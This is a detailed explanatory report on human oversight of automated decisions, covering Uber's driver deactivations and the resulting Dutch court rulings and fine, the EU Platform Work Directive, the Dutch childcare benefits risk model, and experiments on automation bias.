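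In 2021, Uber told an Amsterdam court how it handled drivers suspected of fraud. It said that, depending on how serious the suspected fraud was and how long it had gone on, the driver received a warning or an employee investigated. The software also blocked the driver's access to the app until the driver contacted an Uber employee. If the investigation confirmed a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber could deactivate the account permanently. The Leiden law professor Zwenne reproduces passages of Uber's description in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (2023).

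The other trigger was low ratings from passengers, which could lead to a temporary block or, if they persisted, a permanent one. Passengers used their own judgement when they rated a driver, but none of them decided that the driver should lose the account.

| Reason | Deactivation | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Usually brief | Solely automated (regulator, 2026) |
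| Confirmed fraud | Permanent | Two employees had to agree | Solely automated for three of four drivers (appeal court, 2023) |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent | Never automated | Solely automated (regulator, 2026) |

A temporary block costs the driver the income from those days, while expenses such as a car lease continue. A driver who takes home 120 euros a day loses 360 euros in a three-day block, even if Uber then finds that the detours were legitimate. A permanent deactivation ends the contract. Uber told the four drivers in the main Amsterdam case that its decision was final and it would not reactivate their accounts.

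### Uber's account of its reviewers

All four drivers had received messages accusing them of fraud. Only one message explained what the driver had supposedly done.

Uber told the court that a specialised risk team had investigated. Its members had to follow internal protocols that listed signs of different kinds of fraud, and to consider other facts they thought relevant from their knowledge and experience. Two members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and a third investigated if they disagreed. As Uber described it, this process is at least as thorough as the check in Queensland, where two officials look at each possible phone or seatbelt offence.

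The Amsterdam District Court accepted this description in March 2021 and ruled that the deactivations were not fully automated. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proved if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's description, but they had little way of knowing what happened inside the risk team.

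Uber had itself lost a case a few weeks earlier, when the court ordered it to reinstate six other drivers after it failed to appear. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes Uber as saying it had not known about the case. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. We can learn little from either ruling about the quality of Uber's reviews, because one side's account went unchallenged in each case.

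In the March judgment, the court also assumed that software imposed the temporary blocks without human involvement, but thought they had no lasting effect and therefore fell outside Article 22. The regulator later took the opposite view.

### Why the appeal court called the review little more than symbolic

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of the four drivers. The court said the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to a translation quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers.

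Uber repeated that its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. But it did not explain how these employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

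The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview is an imperfect test of whether a human made the decision. An employee can listen to a driver and still do what the software suggests, and two employees might study a driver's routes carefully without calling anyone. But a driver can confirm or deny that an interview took place. For the other three drivers, the court had only Uber's general description of its procedure.

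The court ruled against Uber on this point because Uber failed to back up its denial. The judgment therefore does not establish that nobody in Kraków opened the three files.

The court decided two related cases on the same day. One concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose computers imposed a financial penalty on the driver when they classed a ride as invalid. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind these penalties, and Gellert and colleagues believed it was the first court in Europe to recognise a right to such an explanation under the GDPR. The other case concerned how Uber allocates rides and sets prices. The appeal court held that these automated decisions, taken together, significantly affected drivers because they determined their potential earnings. Repeated short suspensions could be significant for the same reason.

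### Disputing automation to avoid explaining it

The three drivers won the right to an explanation, at an aggregate level, of the factors behind the decisions and the weight of each, but they did not automatically get their accounts back. Uber had argued that such an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court found that these concerns did not justify withholding everything.

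In October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that had supported the case. The penalty had no upper limit and was still growing. Uber had supplied more information about its human reviewers but nothing about the automated part of the decision, and it again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

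The driver whom Uber had interviewed was not entitled to this explanation, because the appeal court had limited the right to solely automated decisions. Evidence of human involvement therefore took the decision outside Article 22 and also meant that Uber did not have to explain the software.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a University of Amsterdam case note, Metikoš (2023) criticises this result because a person may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role and a human makes the final decision. The wording of the GDPR is ambiguous on this point, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš finds the Dutch court's narrower reading understandable but prefers the Austrian one.

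### The €824,990,000 fine

In 2020, while the Amsterdam cases were under way, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 French drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August. The authority found what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. All of these deactivations significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money from rides while their accounts were blocked.

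The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This is a separate violation, because a company must inform people about such decisions even when the GDPR allows them. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's national regulators cooperate. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the notice appeared in October 2026.

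Neither regulator's notice lists permanent deactivation for fraud among the violations, although that was the subject of the 2023 judgment. The authority may not have examined those decisions, or it may have found some human involvement in them. Such a finding would not contradict the appeal court, which ruled on what Uber could substantiate for three particular drivers.

The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million for giving drivers poor information and €290 million for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both.

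### Uber's defence

Uber's objections to the fine fall under several heads:

- **Temporary suspensions.** It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review.
- **Permanent deactivations.** It denies that it ever automated them, including those for low ratings.
- **Old policies.** In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".
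- **Present safeguards.** It says that it takes decisions affecting drivers' earnings extremely seriously, and that it now provides human reviews, "robust safeguards" and a chance to appeal.
- **Size of the fine.** It calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

The denial about permanent deactivations contradicts the authority's finding, and the appeal may depend on records from the time. Press reports differ slightly on what Uber said. Sterling reports Uber as saying that it had "never" automated these decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, writes that it "no longer" does so, which would imply that it once did. Gore-Langton relied on Reuters for Uber's comments, so "never" is probably the company's position.

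The argument about brief suspensions has some force. If a driver appears to be cheating passengers, a company may reasonably want to prevent the next trip before an employee has time to investigate, much as a bank freezes a card after a suspicious payment. But Uber chose to make the driver wait for the employee's review, and three days may be a long time for someone who lives on daily earnings. Uber's case would have been stronger if it had published how long suspensions lasted and how many ended with the driver cleared.

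Uber has discontinued the policies, which may be relevant to the amount but does not rebut the finding that they were unlawful at the time. The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone whom the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the authority has not published a total.

The amount of the fine depends partly on Uber's size. The maximum was about €1.78 billion, which is 4 per cent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the authority imposed a little under half the maximum. Whatever remains of the fine after the appeal will not compensate the drivers, who have to claim damages separately. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action. Another foundation, WIE International, has already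 brought one against Uber under Article 22, but its claim concerns automated pay and ride allocation, not deactivation, according to the official extract, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*.

### Who has to prove that a human decided

Dutch civil procedure normally requires people to prove the facts on which their claims depend. A deactivated driver would therefore have to prove that nobody in an office in another country had properly reviewed their file. But the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate their compliance, which suggests that Uber should have to prove that a proper review took place.

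Dutch courts have combined these rules in different ways. In March 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Facebook had to prove it had informed its users properly, partly because Facebook held most of the relevant information. Three weeks later, the appeal court in the Uber case left the burden of proof with the drivers but gave Uber a heavier duty to substantiate its denial, for much the same reason.

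The two approaches lead to the same result if the company produces no evidence, as happened with the three drivers. The results can differ if it produces some evidence and the judge remains unsure. If the company has the burden of proof, the driver would then win. Under the appeal court's approach, the company could win by giving a sufficiently detailed account that the driver cannot disprove.

A regulator is in a stronger position than a driver because it can demand internal documents, though the Dutch authority still had to establish the violations itself before it could impose a fine. That power may explain why the French drivers' complaint, though it took six years, led to findings about Uber's general practice, while the Amsterdam lawsuit produced findings about individuals.

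The procedure that Uber described should have generated useful records. For each permanent deactivation, there should have been two employees, two conclusions and, in some cases, a third investigator. A company that wants to prove human involvement could keep:

- a log of when each reviewer opened the case, how long they spent on it and what data they saw;
- written reasons that refer to facts beyond the software's signal;
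- any messages to and from the driver, with a note of how the reviewer dealt with the driver's explanation;
- proof that the reviewer had the power to restore the account;
- totals showing how often reviewers rejected a signal or disagreed with each other.

None of these is conclusive on its own. A log can show that a reviewer who opened a file for 20 seconds didn't have time to read it, but it can't show that a reviewer who kept it open for 20 minutes was thinking about it. A court or regulator would do better to choose a sample of cases and compare the reasons given with the underlying data. Trade secrets are also a weak excuse for withholding most of this material, because a fraudster can't learn which rules triggered a case from the time a reviewer spent on it.

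### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted a directive on platform work (Directive 2024/2831, October 2024) that avoids much of this dispute. It covers companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10 has no exception for contractual necessity or consent, and it applies whether or not a suspension is long enough to be significant. The automatic temporary blocks for suspected fraud would therefore break it even if they lasted only an hour.

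Requiring a person to decide whether to suspend a driver whom passengers have accused of something dangerous could be expensive for companies, because somebody has to be available at night. A driver who really is dangerous may also carry another passenger before an employee reads the report.

The directive also sets out what must happen around the decision:

| Stage | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
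| Before any decision | Employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and protect them from dismissal for doing so |
| When a suspension or termination takes effect | Give written reasons no later than that day |
| If the worker asks for a review | Reply in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks |
| If the decision infringed the worker's rights | Correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, offer compensation |
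| Afterwards | Take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing or abandoning the system if appropriate |

The duty to give reasons and review a decision applies whether an automated system made the decision or only supported it. The driver Uber interviewed would therefore have had a right to reasons, which addresses Metikoš's objection. The last duty in the table requires more than Australian law did after the tribunal's Robodebt rulings, when the department could correct one debt without changing the software.

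These rules on algorithms generally cover self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms often treat drivers as self-employed. However, the provisions on reasons and review do not apply to people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

A company could still have an employee approve every suspension with a click. The directive's requirement that overseers be competent and have authority makes this harder to defend, and courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in its control. But the directive does not specify which records would prove that someone reviewed a case individually, so a judge may lack the same evidence that the Amsterdam court lacked.

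Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers are in a weaker position if their state misses the deadline, because a directive, unlike the GDPR, does not by itself impose obligations on a private company. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a driver cannot sue Uber directly for breaching Article 10. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, so British drivers would still have to rely on the UK's looser data protection law.

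## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where officials acted on a risk score

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office (Dienst Toeslagen), then part of the tax authority, used software called the risk classification model to choose claims for manual review. An official opened the file and decided each of these cases, whereas Robodebt could raise a debt without human review. Even so, officials stopped the benefits of thousands of families and demanded large sums back, sometimes because of a missing document or a small unpaid bill.

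Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated the office in 2020. The state pays in advance, based on parents' expected income and childcare use, and settles the amount after the year ends. Parents who have received too much must repay the excess. The office used the model at the advance stage, partly to catch mistakes before they led to large debts.

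### How the model chose claims

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the monthly routine:

1. The benefits system prepared draft decisions for the coming payments.
2. The model gave each draft a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2.
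3. The office took the drafts with the highest scores, as many as its staff could handle that month.
4. Software removed some of these, for instance where the parent already had an objection or complaint pending.
5. An official checked each remaining claim against the legal conditions.

The risk score had no fixed threshold above which a claim went to an official, so the same claim could be selected for review in a quiet month but not when staff were busy.

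Staff built the model in 2013 from claims that officials had already reviewed and found correct or incorrect. The software identified characteristics that were more common among the incorrect claims and gave them more weight. For example, if mistakes were more frequent when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, a longer distance raised the score. Other indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. Staff later added the results of reviews that the model had prompted, along with some randomly chosen claims, which changed the weights.

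One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A "no" raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as "yes". The office included the indicator because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and because staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The office kept using it for childcare benefit until October 2018.

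According to the ministry, the reviewing officials did not know a claim's score or why it had been selected. They could not defer to a number they had not seen, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. But they worked in a team for "intensive" supervision, and the office's records listed these cases as "high risk", so an official could easily have guessed that a claim was under suspicion without knowing what to look for. In a 2021 pilot for a replacement model, the office told both the official and the claimant why it had selected a claim.

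### What happened to a selected family

Suppose a single mother who earns €15,000 a year asks for more benefit because she needs extra hours of childcare, and the model gives her claim one of the month's highest scores. She keeps her existing benefit, but the increase is delayed. If this were her first claim, she might receive nothing for several months. The ministry has correctly stressed that the model never decided anyone's right to benefit, but the delay followed automatically from the model's selection, without any official deciding to impose it. The ministry accepts that the delay could cause financial difficulties.

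An official then asks her for invoices and proof of payment. If she does not reply, or the office fails to record her reply properly, the official may stop the benefit. The law required the office to send a reminder first and wait for the new deadline to pass. In some procedures, it sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, and in many other cases it sent no reminder. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, examined 600 childcare reviews that followed selection by the model. In 221 of them, the office had recorded no reply or an incomplete one, but it had sent a reminder in only 71 of those.

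Now suppose she sends everything. Her childcare has cost €11,000 so far. The benefit has covered 90 per cent, or €9,900. She should have paid the remaining €1,100 but is €100 behind. If the benefit were proportional to the €10,900 actually paid, she would be entitled to €9,810 and would have to repay €90. Until late 2019, however, an official could stop the benefit and claim back the full €9,900 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

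A large debt could also make her look dishonest. The office labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could disqualify them from a personal payment plan. It sometimes applied the label automatically to anyone whose debt exceeded a certain amount. The office was then inferring a parent's state of mind from a fact that did not establish it, as the Michigan system did when it treated silence as proof of fraud.

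The office's figures for 2014 to 2019 are in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. They cover 26,054 reviews of childcare claims:

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 1,813 | 7% |

On average, the reviews cut a benefit of almost €10,000 by about 45 per cent. Parents received the "intent or gross negligence" label after 3,085 reviews. They objected after only 1,619 reviews, or about 6 per cent, although 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision in the 2024 study's sample succeeded.

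### Which parents the model selected

The model did not spread these reviews evenly. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in 2022, compares the selected parents with everyone who received childcare benefit:

| | Selected parents | All recipients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
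| Median time since activation of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row refers to another of the model's indicators, how long ago a person was given their citizen service number, which everyone registered in the Netherlands has. The office's documentation described this indicator as a way to find out how long somebody had been in the country. It could therefore partly stand in for nationality, so removing the citizenship question did not by itself make the model neutral.

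Nationality alone was never enough for selection. Most selected parents scored high on several indicators, and the ministry says it cannot isolate the effect of any single one. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, because parents with low incomes receive the highest benefits and a mistake can therefore leave them with the largest debts.

Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 63 per cent of reviews, but that figure depends partly on how they worked, not only on how well the model found mistakes. If they stopped a benefit because a letter had gone unanswered, the claim presumably counted as incorrect, even if the parent was fully entitled to the money. Staff then used such results to train the model, so it may have learned to find parents who would struggle with the paperwork, as well as parents who had claimed too much.

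Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if police stop one group more often, their records will contain more offences by that group, and software trained on those records will send officers back to the same people. The bias can grow with each round. The benefits office added a random sample to its training data, which was a sensible protection against this. The ministry also reports that the model gave nationality less weight as it received more examples of correct claims by people without Dutch nationality, so the feedback did not always make matters worse. However, neither of the office's analyses compares the model's results with those of the random sample, which would show how much better than chance the model was, and for whom.

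### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International made the model famous with its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). In the accompanying announcement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty said that racial profiling was part of the model's design and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud "as a result". It was more cautious in its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), where it called the model a small but important and neglected aspect of the scandal.

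The numbers support the more cautious version. The model sent the childcare claims of 20,022 people for review from 2014 to 2019, and the state had recognised 4,451 of them as victims by the time of the office's analysis. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund puts the number of wrongly accused families at more than 20,000, so the model had selected less than a quarter of them. Some of the 4,451 may also have suffered because of a different check in another year.

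The number of recognised victims is an imperfect measure because the state deliberately set a generous standard for recognition. If a parent said no letter had arrived and the office could not find a copy, the office accepted the parent's account. In 2024, staff learned of a log of letters sent and replies received that might have changed some of their conversations with parents. The government decided not to reopen cases in which it had already recognised the parent as a victim.

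Many other victims came to the office's attention through group fraud investigations. A tax authority team known as CAF looked for childminding agencies and other intermediaries that might be helping their clients to cheat. If CAF suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all the agency's clients, including parents against whom it had no individual evidence. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the office had not used the model in CAF investigations, but corrected this four months later. Staff had added risk scores to the assessments of a team that helped to start such investigations. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores had not directly caused the office to cut or stop benefits.

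The strict reading of the law did much more damage. It turned the invented mother's €90 into €9,900, regardless of how the office had found her file. Her appeal would probably have failed even if the judge had read every page, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019.

Political pressure helped keep the policy strict. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the final report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament (the Tweede Kamer), found that the house's own members had actively contributed to harsh fraud policies and neglected their duties as legislators. The media had encouraged those policies too, although they also helped expose the scandal. The inquiry criticised the requirement that extra enforcement pay for itself through the money it saved or recovered, which gave the office a financial incentive to find debts.

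The inquiry also concluded that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The ministry implicitly disputes the point about indicators, since it maintains that the office used only those with predictive value. On a narrower question, the AP found that processing nationality for the model was unlawful and discriminatory because the office had less intrusive ways to achieve its aim. It did not need to establish how many parents had lost money as a result.

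The benefits office's 2024 study comes closest to testing whether officials treated parents more harshly when the model had selected them. It compared these parents with others whom the office had checked because they received large benefits. Among 500 childcare reviews in each group, 146 of the model's cases and 145 of the others involved people whom the state later recognised as victims. The study concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. Two outside professors reviewed its design and results.

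The researchers chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so the sample can't show whether the cases selected by the model were more likely to end in a stopped benefit. It does show that officials followed much the same bad procedure in both groups. They sent even fewer reminders to the parents whom the model had not selected.

The model made the harm more unequal, but its severity depended largely on the rules. If the office had chosen parents by lottery and kept its rules, it would probably still have ruined families. More of the selected parents would have had a partner and a higher income, and some could have survived losing a year's benefit. Under fairer rules, the model would still have subjected poorer parents and parents without Dutch nationality to more checks and delays, but most would have faced small corrections.

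### Ministers, fines and prosecutors

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents. This was political accountability at the highest level, but its practical effect was limited because an election was already due two months later and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The violations included using nationality in the risk model and storing the second nationality of Dutch citizens until June 2020. In April 2022 the authority issued another fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate register in which the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud. The fines publicly established that the state had broken the law, but the money went from one part of the state to another.

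In 2020 the finance ministry itself reported possible crimes by officials, including discrimination and extortion. In January 2021 the Public Prosecution Service decided not to open a criminal investigation. Under Dutch law, officials commit this kind of extortion only if they know that the money is not owed. That would be hard to prove against officials who applied a rule that the highest administrative court had approved.

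### Compensation in 2026

Some families have waited longer for compensation than the model was in use. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if their losses were greater. By March 2026 the state had finished its main assessment of every parent, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanvullende informatie t.b.v. Commissiedebat Hersteloperatie toeslagen op 19 maart 2026* (2026). About 19,000 parents had applied for additional damages, and about 3,300 of them had received a settlement or a formal decision.

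The government wants to make everyone else an offer by the end of 2027. It hoped many would use its new online service, which can produce an offer within a month. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five parents prefer to tell their story to the SGH foundation. Their choice is understandable after years of dealing with an office that lost their documents. In September, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the target.

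The state may also owe more to the children of affected parents. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one such parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in parliament on 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Whether the reviewing officials should have answered

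No reviewing official appears to have faced any personal penalty. The inquiry did question people with more influence over the system. In October 2023, it questioned in public the official who had led the enforcement and intelligence team from 2011 to 2018 (Tweede Kamer, 2023). It also questioned a manager from Deloitte, the consultancy the office had hired to develop the model further (Tweede Kamer). Both had to explain their work to the inquiry, which could judge it but had no power to punish them.

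Punishing the reviewers as a group would have been unfair. Their superiors did not tell them why a case had reached them, the office's procedures included unlawful letters, and the courts supported the strict rule. Reminders were also missing in both groups that the 2024 study compared, which suggests an organisational habit more than a few careless individuals.

But the law did not dictate everything the reviewers did. They could telephone a parent before making a decision, and in 96 of the 600 childcare cases in the model's sample they called the parent or someone else involved. They also decided whether to flag a parent so that every later change would go to manual review. The guidelines gave no firm instructions on this, and reviewers added the flag in 233 of the 600 cases. An official who ignored documents that had arrived, or flagged a parent without any reason, could fairly have been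 required to explain why.

Investigators could often have established what the official did, because 561 of the 600 sampled files contained a report of the review. The office deliberately did not ask its researchers to judge the officials' choices. In Bovens's terms, it avoided the laborious option of holding each person to account for their own contribution.

The case for holding individuals accountable is strongest for officials who were warned and had the power to act. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the benefits office and now the state secretary in charge of compensation, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated parents in one of the group investigations wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

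## How reviewers treat machine recommendations in experiments and in office records

The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims never saw the risk scores used to select those claims. Most reviewers do see what the software recommends, and their job is to notice when it is wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how well people do this, at first with students in simulated cockpits and more recently with bankers, recruiters and civil servants. Agencies' own records also show how often officials depart from a recommendation in real cases.

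### The cockpit experiment and early tests of risk scores

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students had to respond to events shown on the gauges of a flight simulator. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes made mistakes. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

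The students were novices, and their mistakes harmed nobody. They could also read the correct answer off a dial, which a benefits officer can rarely do. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that much of the research on automation bias used tasks like theirs, such as flying a plane or diagnosing an illness. When people have to predict what somebody will do, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people stop relying on software after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

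Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if released, and showed some of them a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. A high score also raised their estimates roughly a quarter more for Black defendants than for white ones.

Here the reviewers made the results worse by disagreeing with the software. But they had only a short description of each defendant, so they were unlikely to know anything relevant that the score left out. A judge who has heard from the defendant's lawyer may have a better reason to disagree.

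### Reviewers who follow advice selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands defer to algorithms in particular or to advice in general. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first study, with 605 people, the algorithm group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the expert group.

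A second study, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from software or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence.

The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm's advice either, but this time there was no sign of selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials who had followed the news for months would also have known which answers looked right in a questionnaire. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, and it is unclear how officials behave outside studies.

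The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a more realistic experiment with people who hire or lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe its three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would pay back borrowed money. They served as the "applicants".
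2. The researchers trained models to predict these results from each applicant's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, while a "fair" version did not.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals each chose between two applicants, 12 times over, and were paid according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's.

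The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had changed each grade. The professionals were still just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians.

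A conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reports that people followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. This is low for a choice between two applicants, since tossing a coin would match the advice about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team that worked on the study, initially reported that overseers had "largely ignored" the advice. Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised instead that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. Both descriptions can be true, since the professionals often rejected the advice but were no more likely to do so when it was unfair.

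This result is discouraging for the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because these professionals had received a more specific warning than that. But they were paid only about five euros to choose between two columns of data, and they could not meet the applicants. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

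### Advice modelled on language models

Deference was much stronger in a 2025 University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as a name or membership of a student union signalled their race. Participants had no advice in the first round, then received recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias, and based its level on their earlier tests of three common AI systems.

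*The Overreliance Trap*, an analysis by the software vendor OwnYourAI, reports a sample of 528 people. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they selected candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the advice favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

The candidates' equal qualifications probably explain much of the difference from the Commission's experiment. Participants had no strong reason to prefer one candidate, so the recommendation could determine their choice. The bias was also hard to notice, because any single choice was defensible and the pattern appeared only across many choices. A recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time never sees that pattern, so reviewing each case carefully would not necessarily help.

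Most of the other findings predate current systems. The 1999 experiment tested an aid in a simple flight simulator, and Green and Chen's participants saw a numerical score. Even in 2023, the Commission's professionals used a conventional statistical model that graded each applicant. Current language models can write a fluent justification for whatever they recommend, and much less is known about how such justifications affect officials who impose penalties.

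There is some reason to expect newer systems to make review harder. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) cites research in which explanations led people to rely on software too much. On the other hand, newer systems are often much more accurate, so following them is more often right. But their mistakes may be harder to anticipate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they handle some difficult tasks well and fail at simpler ones. A reviewer who has seen the software handle a complicated case correctly may not think to check an easy one.

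### Polish job centres and Spanish police

Green (2022) concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. In records from two European systems, officials almost never disagreed with the software, which seems to support this conclusion.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor entered the person's answers to a set of questions, and software assigned a profile that determined what help the person could get. People with the third profile were eligible for very little. Counsellors could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. It attributed this to a lack of time, fear of having to justify a change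 to superiors, and a belief that the computer was objective. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules for profiling were not set out in an act of parliament, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

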